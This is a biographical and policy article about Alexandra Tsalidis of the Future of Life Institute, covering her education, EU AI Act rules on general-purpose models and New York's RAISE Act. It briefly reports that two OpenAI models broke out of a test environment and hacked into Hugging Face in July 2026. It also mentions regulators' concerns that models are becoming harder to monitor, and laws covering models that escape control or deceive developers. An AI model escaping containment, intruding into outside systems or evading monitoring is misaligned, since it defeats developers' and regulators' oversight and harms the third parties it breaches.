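# Alexandra Tsalidis: education, career and policy work at the Future of Life Institute

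## Education and early research in law, bioethics and neuroscience

Alexandra Tsalidis is an AI policy specialist who trained in law at the University of Cambridge and in bioethics at Harvard Medical School. Bioethics is the study of moral and policy questions raised by medicine and the life sciences. She is State Engagement Specialist on the U.S. policy team at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to FLI's staff page *Alexandra Tsalidis*. FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all advanced AI.

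Before joining FLI in 2023 on a six-month fellowship, Tsalidis earned two degrees and held research posts in two Harvard laboratories that studied the ethics of AI.

### Degrees in law and bioethics

Tsalidis's first degree was a BA in Law from Cambridge, where the course covers the core of English law, including contract, tort, criminal law and constitutional law. Her public profiles don't give dates for the degree or mention a specialism. Her profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, also lists work as a legal intern and a research intern, but doesn't name the employers.

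Profiles of Tsalidis give different titles for her Harvard degree. FLI lists a "Master in Bioethics" and The Org an "MS in Bioethics". Master of Bioethics, or MBE, is the better-supported title because Harvard used it in 2023. It appears on the cover of the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Master of Bioethics Capstone Symposia* (2023), a booklet of the final projects that Tsalidis and her classmates presented that May. Elsewhere the Center uses "Master of Science in Bioethics". Its profile of Kristina Baldwin Larson, who teaches on the programme, uses that name for the programme but "MBE" for the degree she earned there earlier. A change of name would explain this, though the Center's pages do not mention one.

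The programme mixes ethics, law and medicine. Larson teaches its foundations curriculum and a course on infectious disease. Lauren Walsh, a health care lawyer, teaches the ethical and legal implications of biotechnology and of research on human subjects, according to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' page *Lauren Walsh, MA, JD*. Many of the students in the 2023 booklet were already practising doctors, nurses or lawyers. For example, a children's intensive care doctor studied whether clinicians may ethically quit, and a patent lawyer examined how exceptions to patent rules could bring medicines to poorer countries.

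### The Open Payments project

Tsalidis's own project examined how well Open Payments, a US federal database, helps to identify financial conflicts of interest among physicians who do research. A scientist has such a conflict when testing a medical product while taking payments from its manufacturer, which can distort the research and damage the institution behind it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services publishes the database, and companies must report their payments to physicians in it.

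She reviewed the literature on the ethics of these conflicts and then ran more than 3,400 searches for physicians employed at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. For each physician, she recorded whether companies had disclosed any payments for 2021 and, if so, who paid, how much and for what. She also counted the transactions under "General Payments", which covers items such as consulting fees, travel and meals. Her mentor was Emma J. Kagel, a conflict of interest specialist at Beth Israel Lahey Health.

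Only a minority of the physicians had disclosed payments for 2021, and fewer still had payments related to research. The payments were unevenly distributed. Sometimes the same company had made both a research payment and general payments, which a hospital might well want to look into. Tsalidis concluded that Open Payments is useful for finding researchers with significant financial ties to the industry, and that hospitals can use it to reduce their risk.

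The abstract in the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics booklet has no percentages or dollar amounts, so it is hard to tell how uneven the payments were. Searching the database finds only the payments that companies reported. Measuring how many conflicts it misses would require comparing it with a second record, such as the physicians' own declarations to the hospital, and the abstract mentions no such comparison. The finding that the database can be useful is therefore better supported than any claim about how effective it is.

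The project, which did not concern AI, is the only academic work by Tsalidis known from these years. It exists as a one-page abstract rather than a journal article.

### The Shen Lab

Tsalidis worked on AI elsewhere at Harvard, in the Center for Bioethics. FLI describes her as a former research assistant at the center's Shen Lab, and the capstone booklet calls her an AI ethics researcher there. Neither source gives dates, but the booklet places the work before May 2023.

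The lab belongs to Francis Shen, who holds a law degree and a doctorate from Harvard and is now a law professor at the University of Minnesota with a part-time Harvard post, according to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Francis Shen, JD, PhD*. Shen helped establish the field of law and neuroscience, which examines, for example, what courts can and cannot learn from brain science. The lab's questions include how to distribute new technologies fairly, what brain researchers owe to the people they study, and how the legal system can use AI and neuroscience effectively, according to its own description on Harvard University's page *Francis Shen*. The lab combines legal and ethical analysis with the empirical methods of social science.

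Two of Shen's projects with other researchers from around this time are practical examples of those questions. No public document connects Tsalidis with either project.

One was part of Bridge2AI, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health to expand the use of AI in biomedical research. Shen joined the ethics team of CHoRUS, a Bridge2AI project based at Massachusetts General Hospital. Bandura and Fox-Smith (2022) reported in *Building a Bridge2AI*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that the project aimed to improve recovery from acute illness with software that flags patients who may need critical care, such as those with sepsis or heart failure. The main ethical worry was that existing medical datasets often lack diversity, so software trained on them may serve some groups of patients badly. Shen argued for "anticipatory governance", which means thinking about a technology's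 problems during research instead of waiting for them to arise. The project had only just begun and had no results to report.

The other project, which led to detailed guidance, dealt with digital phenotyping, the use of data from phones, watches and other devices to study a person's behaviour and health. Shen worked on it with colleagues at the Center, at McLean Hospital's Institute for Technology in Psychiatry and at other institutions. In *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, Shen, Baum and colleagues (2023) asked when, if ever, researchers should tell participants what the data show about them. Tsalidis is not among the paper's 28 authors.

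Shen and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical study of mental illness in young adults. An app collects participants' locations, messages, web searches, sleep and heart rate, and machine learning software analyses the data. The researchers are looking for signs that symptoms are getting better or worse, but they will probably also learn who is buying drugs, driving drunk or thinking about suicide. Shen and colleagues ask whether the researchers should send each participant results every day, as they could.

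The working group started from existing guidelines for returning genetic results but found them insufficient on their own. Receiving a genetic result does not change a person's genes, whereas a message about someone's drinking may well change how they drink, for better or worse. Results from the devices can also arrive hourly, and the devices pick up information about family members and others who never agreed to take part.

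Much of the argument depends on how a measurement becomes a result. A phone's raw location readings become processed data when software counts how often the owner left home. That count becomes a result only when a person or algorithm interprets it, for instance by comparing it with the owner's usual habits. Errors can enter at each step. Suppose software infers from a visit to a cash machine, a trip to a place known for drug sales and a jump in heart rate that a participant is about to relapse into heroin use. The sensors may be wrong, perhaps because a blood pressure monitor was jostled on a bicycle. Even if every reading is accurate, the pattern may not predict relapse.

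AI adds to the uncertainty. Shen and colleagues warn that software trained on unrepresentative samples may be more likely to mislabel the speech or activity of people from minority groups. They also suggest more caution with machine learning results that no person has checked.

Their answer is to weigh benefit against risk for each kind of result:

- Researchers should return high-risk results, such as those that reveal drug use or sexual activity, only when the benefit is high, as it might be if a warning could prevent self-harm.
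- Where the risk is small and the possible benefit significant, as it may be with a sleep report, participants should have the option of seeing the result.
- Some cases remain uncertain on both counts. A device may record pauses in breathing at night, which could be a sign of sleep apnea or a fault in the device.

Researchers should decide on their plan before the study begins and review it at least once a year. For young people with mental illness, they should consider having a trained professional, rather than an app, deliver some of the results.

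The framework is based on expert judgement, and the working group did not test it on participants. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there was very little evidence on how receiving or not receiving such results affects people. Several authors also disclosed commercial interests. For example, Justin Baker had received consulting fees and equity options from the company Mindstrong Health, Jukka-Pekka Onnela had co-founded a digital phenotyping business, and Ipsit Vahia was a consultant for the drug company Otsuka. These disclosures do not show that the advice is biased, but Tsalidis was looking for ties of this sort in her capstone.

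Shen and colleagues had pointed out that genetics has trained counsellors to explain results to people, while digital phenotyping has none. A published reply to the paper, *Balancing the Double-Edged Implications of AI in Psychiatric Digital Phenotyping*, raises the possibility that AI chatbots could do this job, but also treats their unpredictability as a serious risk, especially when nobody supervises them.

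### The Ethical Intelligence Lab

Tsalidis was also an affiliated researcher in the Ethical Intelligence Lab at Harvard Business School, according to an earlier version of her Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography, *Alexandra Tsalidis*, from when she was a Policy Researcher at the institute. FLI's current version omits the post, probably for brevity, since the 2023 Harvard booklet also lists it.

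The lab's director is Julian De Freitas, a psychologist in the business school's marketing unit who studies how consumers deal with AI, including autonomous systems and social chatbots, according to his profile on ScholarLink, a website for prospective graduate students. He looks at how people respond to AI products and how those products affect their ethical decisions, while Shen's projects concern what researchers and hospitals owe to the people whose data they use.

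It is not clear what Tsalidis worked on there. FLI and Harvard name the lab but don't describe her projects. De Freitas's 2024 and 2025 working papers on companion chatbots came out after she had moved to FLI, so they are weak evidence of what she did.

### Stated interest in AI

Tsalidis's short biography in the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics booklet comes closest to stating a motive for her move into AI policy. It describes her interest in the issues posed by new technologies, particularly AI, and her belief that bioethics frameworks can help shape how new medical devices are introduced and regulated. After graduating, she hoped to use her ethics training to "help shape a future of equitable AI development".

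Those aims are close to the work of the Shen Lab, which regularly dealt with fairness and the regulation of medical technology. They are further from FLI's main concern, extreme risks from advanced AI, which the biography does not mention. Nor does it indicate why she would choose FLI over an employer such as a hospital or a medical regulator. She joined FLI the same year.

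## The 2023 fellowship and research on European AI policy

Tsalidis joined FLI in 2023 through a fellowship for people entering European AI policy, and stayed on as a Policy Researcher. European lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. FLI pressed for strict rules on the most capable models. Her name is not known to appear on any FLI paper on the subject from these years, so her role in that work is unclear.

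### The Talos Fellowship

FLI's earlier biography of Tsalidis names Training for Good as the fellowship's organiser, while its current one names Talos Network. According to *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, a donor appeal by Conrad, a Talos staff member, Cillian Crosson founded Training for Good in 2021, and it later split into Talos Network and a separate body called Tarbell. Talos kept the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and renamed it the Talos Fellowship.

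The programme is open to applicants early in their careers, and in 2024 it strongly preferred EU citizens. Fellows first take an eight-week course on the basics of EU AI policy, then spend seven days in Brussels attending workshops and meeting people who work on AI policy. The last stage is a placement of four to six months at a think tank or similar organisation, though some fellows in 2024 took only the training. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that hosts some of the placements, says in its announcement *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos pays for them. In 2024 the stipend was €2,000 a month.

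These details date from after Tsalidis's fellowship, and her year may have differed a little. Her placement at FLI lasted six months, according to The Org. FLI has taken other fellows by the same route, including Santeri Koivula, who came for five months to study how plausible different large-scale AI risks are, according to FLI's *Santeri Koivula*.

By the time of the appeal, 66 people had graduated from the fellowship. Conrad wrote that many of them now worked at the EU's AI Office or in senior posts at Brussels think tanks, and that many placements turned into full-time jobs, as Tsalidis's did. He gave no percentages, so it is unclear how typical her path was. He put the cost of an extra placement at $18,000.

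FLI also funds Talos, and published a grant of $129,000 for the fellowship on 17 July 2026, according to FLI's *Talos Network* (2026). At Conrad's price per placement, that would pay for about seven. The grant came about three years after Tsalidis joined FLI and has no bearing on how she got her place.

### The policy researcher post

According to FLI's earlier biography, Tsalidis's research focused on "analysing European AI policies and their effectiveness in mitigating AI risks". FLI does not say which policies she analysed or when she moved from fellow to permanent researcher. FLI's European work in these years centred on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products.

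### The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models

Much of the AI Act regulates AI according to its use. Software that helps select job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than a spam filter. This approach works poorly for a model that can do both tasks and many others, so the Act also puts duties on the companies that develop such models.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor, advises companies to have all four ready for inspection.

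Some models also carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Article 55 gives their providers further duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including with tests that try to make it behave badly.
- They must assess the systemic risks and reduce them.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

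Providers can sign a code of practice that spells out how to meet these duties, or show that they comply in some other way.

The Act uses the amount of computation that went into training to decide which models belong in the stricter class. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

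If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. The total passes the 10²⁵ threshold on the 29th day. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach a threshold of 10²⁶.

The threshold is easy to check but is only a rough guide to danger, because a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The Centre for Future Generations calls it imperfect but the best test currently available, and notes that it is stricter than the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order. It also criticises loopholes in the rules for the largest models and warns that the requirements could quickly become outdated. Under the law, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold,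 and the European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, as FLI's *AI Act Implementation* (2024) explains.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

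Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FLI's guide to the Act. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or later. They also made the AI Office responsible for enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

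Doubts about how much the regulators could monitor had already arisen in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

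In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by FLI).

So far the known enforcement consists of questions. An open letter that Uuk summarised in the same issue urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, including several civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their own models. Such checks require staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement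 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### What FLI argued in 2023 and 2024

FLI had asked for outside checks on developers while lawmakers were still writing the Act. In July 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were negotiating the final text. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out what the institute wanted from them.

They mainly argued that responsibility should lie with the companies that build general-purpose systems. A small firm that adds a chatbot to its product did not choose the training data or the design, and can do little about a flaw in either. The original developer knows the system better and has more money to fix it.

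The Council's draft would have undermined this by exempting developers from their obligations if they ruled out all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk called on lawmakers to delete the exemption because it would let the largest companies pass the whole burden to their customers.

Brakel and Uuk also wanted independent assessors to certify each system before release. Under the Council's draft, developers would have carried out the assessment themselves. The two argued that companies could not be trusted to police themselves when their models kept developing abilities nobody had predicted, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged the need for independent audits.

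A third proposal, borrowed from banking, would require developers to run "know your customer" checks. A developer would find out how a business customer plans to use the system and check later whether it is following that plan. If a check revealed a risk, the developer could ask the customer to change how it uses the system or could cut off its access. Brakel and Uuk thought the cost would be modest because the checks would probably cover only select customers.

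Finally, they supported the Parliament's plan for an AI Office, but wanted it to be independent, to hold regular talks with developers and civil society, and to give vetted researchers access to advanced models.

The final law met some of these demands. It does not exempt developers just because they rule out high-risk uses, and there is an AI Office, although it is part of the Commission. The law does not generally require outside certification before release, and the open letter of November 2026 included the complaint that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. These outcomes don't show how much influence FLI had, because the Parliament had proposed the Office before FLI endorsed it and many other groups were lobbying on the same text.

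FLI's second document from this period, *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), responded to the Commission's request for views on the subject. It said that a few companies controlled almost everything a developer needs. Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had two thirds of the cloud computing market. In 2022 companies produced 32 leading models and universities produced only three, which made it harder for academics to study the risks of the best systems.

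According to FLI, this concentration reinforces itself. A good model attracts users, whose payments and data help build a better one. Customers who have built products on one model are reluctant to switch. Models that anyone can download do not solve the problem, because their developers still depend on the same suppliers. Meta's Llama 2 ran on Microsoft's cloud, for instance, and a model from the French company Mistral ran on Google's.

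The submission treats competition partly as a safety matter. If a whole economy relies on a few models and cloud providers, a single flaw or cyberattack can damage many sectors at once. Very large companies may also treat fines as a running cost, which would weaken laws such as the AI Act. FLI suggested regulating large cloud and model providers like public utilities. It also asked the Commission to consider whether to bar companies from owning both general-purpose models and other platforms that let them abuse their position.

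### The objection about European competitiveness

The main objection to FLI's position was that strict rules would hold back Europe's own AI developers. The French government made a version of this argument about the computing threshold. It wanted 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁵, partly because it feared that Mistral, a young company, would reach the lower figure within a year and then have the same extra duties as its much richer American rivals.

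In 2023, Brakel and Uuk had already answered the general objection by arguing that computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would determine whether European AI succeeded. London, outside the EU, had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined. They added that good rules could help European companies build a reputation for trustworthy products, as in commercial aviation. The risk of death in that industry fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while traffic grew by 5% a year.

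Those figures support only part of the reply. They suggest that Europe's weakness had other causes, since the AI Act did not yet exist, but they cannot show what the Act would cost a European developer once it applied. The aviation example shows that an industry can grow under heavy regulation, but not that regulation caused the growth. Airlines were also a mature business by 1998.

In early 2024 Mistral made a deal with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment and the use of Microsoft's supercomputers. FLI argued in its answer on Mistral that a company can reach 10²⁵ operations only with backing from a technology giant, so a higher threshold would mostly benefit the giants.

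This is a reasonable point about access to computers, but a weaker one about money. By FLI's own account, Mistral had raised €385 million, about 25 times what Microsoft invested. A partnership with a large company also doesn't give a start-up access to that company's legal department. The stronger argument for the lower threshold is safety, because if a model can cause large-scale harm, the size of the company that trained it makes little difference to the people it harms. Whether 10²⁵ is the right threshold is a separate question, which neither company's finances can settle.

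### Tsalidis's part in this work

It is unclear how much of this Tsalidis worked on. The 2023 paper names only Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk as authors. FLI has not published the month she joined, so she may not yet have been there when the paper came out in July. The 2024 submission is signed "Policy Team", which she may well have belonged to by then, but the signature does not show who wrote what.

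FLI also runs a website that explains the AI Act to the public. Its March 2024 guide to the AI Office appears under Taylor Jones's name, as do several explainers from later that year. Jones's name is on both job notices and legal summaries, so Jones may have posted the articles without writing all of them. The February 2024 guide to the Act's timetable has no byline.

FLI sometimes credits individuals for their European work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* names Eliška Andrš, another Policy Researcher, as the writer of an overview of enforcement. FLI's *Risto Uuk* says that Uuk, now its head of European policy and research, helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Tsalidis's biographies describe no comparable contribution and list no papers, talks or interviews on EU policy. The best evidence of what she did in the post is FLI's one-sentence description of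 her research.

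## Work on AI safety policy in the US states

Tsalidis now works on US state policy instead of European law. As State Engagement Specialist, she deals with "how states can adopt and enforce effective AI safety policies", according to her current Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography. The job combines research with advocacy, while her older FLI biography mentioned only research. States matter to a group like FLI because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time.

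### The State Engagement Specialist post

FLI has not published the date Tsalidis changed jobs. Her new title appears in two successive versions of FLI's staff list, *Our people*, so she held the post before the latest update, but neither version is dated. The Org still lists her as a Policy Researcher. She could have changed jobs at any time between the end of her fellowship and November 2026.

Her colleagues on the policy staff include Michael Kleinman, the Head of U.S. Policy, and Dalia Hashad, the Chief State Affairs Officer. Hashad also leads FLI's work on child safety and used to direct Amnesty International's USA programme, according to FLI's *Dalia Hashad*. The staff list does not show who reports to whom.

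There is no known testimony, letter or public statement by Tsalidis on a state bill. This is weak evidence about how active she has been. General web and news searches are unreliable here, because each legislature keeps its own records and some hearings exist only as video. Advocates also do much of their work in private meetings with lawmakers and their staff.

FLI has publicly supported state legislation. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, applauded the "vital legislation" and said that 82% of Republicans wanted limits on what AI may do. General support for limits doesn't show support for any particular bill. Kleinman's praise for one state's law also doesn't show what FLI would accept in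 a federal law that replaced it.

### How New York's RAISE Act became law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows what adopting and enforcing a state safety policy involves, but no public document connects Tsalidis with it.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill. The Senate version dates from 27 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), and the legislature passed it that June. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the focus on transparency in New York's bill and similar ones elsewhere partly to the dispute over SB 1047. The new bills left out some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

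New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed the requirement during the bill's passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Brakel and Uuk had asked the EU for independent assessment in 2023, also without success.

It is unclear whether a committee held a public hearing on the bill. When New York lawmakers hold hearings on AI, outside groups can send written evidence. In *Testimony* for a hearing on AI risk, for example, one group argued that lawmakers should define "high risk" AI by its intended use and audience instead of the computing cost. The group was worried about harms that already affect marginalised and working-class New Yorkers. The RAISE Act instead covers models based on computing power and focuses on catastrophes.

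The most important negotiations came after the legislature had voted. New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers promptly amend it, which is called a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Technology companies and other interested parties had pressed their views aggressively, which led Hochul to soften the law, according to the New York Law Journal (2025).

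The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also used revenue instead of computing to determine which developers count as large, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Unlike California's law, the final law created an oversight office, paid for by the large developers. The Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026 and the Assembly followed in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March, exactly a year after the original bill was introduced.

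The bill passed in June 2025, but its penalties and definitions were open to negotiation for the next six months, so an outside group that stopped working on it in June would have missed those negotiations.

### What the law requires

The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

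The final text, published by the New York State Senate, gives large developers these main duties:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft.
- With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part.
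- They must send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally, normally every three months.
- They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- They must register, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the oversight office's costs.

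Each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its promises, but the state does not set a level of safety that a model has to reach. This approach lets safety practices change as the technology does, but it may also encourage companies to promise little or write vaguely. Publishing the frameworks partly addresses this problem, because researchers and journalists can compare them and point out weak ones.

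The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 might therefore not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

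### Enforcement

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet tested it in practice. The new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that the office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former compliance chief at an AI security company.

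DIGIT opened registration on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to bring cases under the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said it was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue. Under the AI Act, the maximum is at least 3%. New York's penalties are unlikely to worry the richest developers much, although a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause on the attorney general's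 penalties names only large ones.

Outside groups cannot sue under the Act, but members of the public may report incidents to DIGIT, and the attorney general has publicised a portal for whistleblowers from technology companies. DIGIT can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, and state agencies normally invite public comments on draft rules. From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the law.

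Confidentiality will limit what these groups can learn. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the annual report may describe incidents only in anonymous, combined form. However, DIGIT can pass reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials elsewhere but would not give the public more information.

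### The dispute over federal preemption

A federal law could override much of this work. Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress has barred the states from regulating a subject.

By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills, already more than in all of 2024, according to *AI regulation is coming to your state* by FREOPP, a think tank critical of state regulation. FREOPP expects that most of these bills won't make anyone safer. The count includes bills on any AI subject, so it is a poor measure of activity on extreme risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, gives examples of frontier-model laws or bills in only five states: California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

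In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The sponsors of the RAISE Act called this "abdication" in a statement published by the New York State Senate, and the proposal failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also told federal agencies to withhold some funding, such as rural broadband money, from states that kept "burdensome" AI laws, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from the Office of Senator Mike Moore.

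An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and opponents have challenged this one in court. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

Members of Congress have since offered national safety rules in exchange for limits on state AI laws. Novak (2026) reported in *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have required large developers to keep the government informed about their frontier models. The draft would also have banned new state laws on AI development for three years. MacKenzie warned in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the draft threatened protections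 for children, workers and artists.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft into the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause is meant to cover only state laws on catastrophic risk. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the new bill after Trahan worked with the group on its criticisms, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill shortened the incident reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as New York's, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

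By September, Senate negotiators had a draft of their own. It would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reported that in October Hawaii's senior senator, Brian Schatz, was still urging Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened.

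### Would state laws create a costly patchwork?

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. According to an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, a pig farmer can build special pens to satisfy California, but an AI company cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. A change made for one state would therefore affect users everywhere.

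This is a serious objection to laws that dictate how a company trains a model, but a weaker one to the RAISE Act and SB 53, which mainly require documents and reports. The two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and much of New York's wording comes from California's law, so a company can write one framework for both. California allows 15 days to report an incident, so a report sent within New York's 72 hours would meet both deadlines. The remaining costs, such as New York's registration and fees, are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

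Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, told a House committee that confusing and costly rules are especially hard on small technology companies. This argument is stronger against some of the other 1,561 bills than against the frontier laws, because few small companies can afford to train a model above the threshold.

The states also appear to be coordinating. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently intended as a set. Lawmakers behind all three have signed a joint letter calling for a safety agreement between AI companies, according to the California State Senate. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

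But the next state doesn't have to follow the same model. Illinois went further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires independent audits, a provision New York had dropped. New York's office could also add its own reporting requirements.

A second complaint, which convergence does not resolve, is that one legislature can in effect set national policy if companies find it easiest to follow the strictest law everywhere. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States" should not have that power. The states' best reply is that Congress could have set a national standard and has not. Neil Richards, a law professor, testified to Congress against denying states the power to act.

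The FRONTIER Act would supply such a standard, and one of its supporters in the House, Representative Peters, prefers it to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private organisations that are supposed to check companies' safety work would take years to set up. The group also criticises the lack of an end date for preemption. Congress could meet the first criticism by keeping state laws in force until the federal checks are working, though companies would have to comply with the state rules in the meantime.
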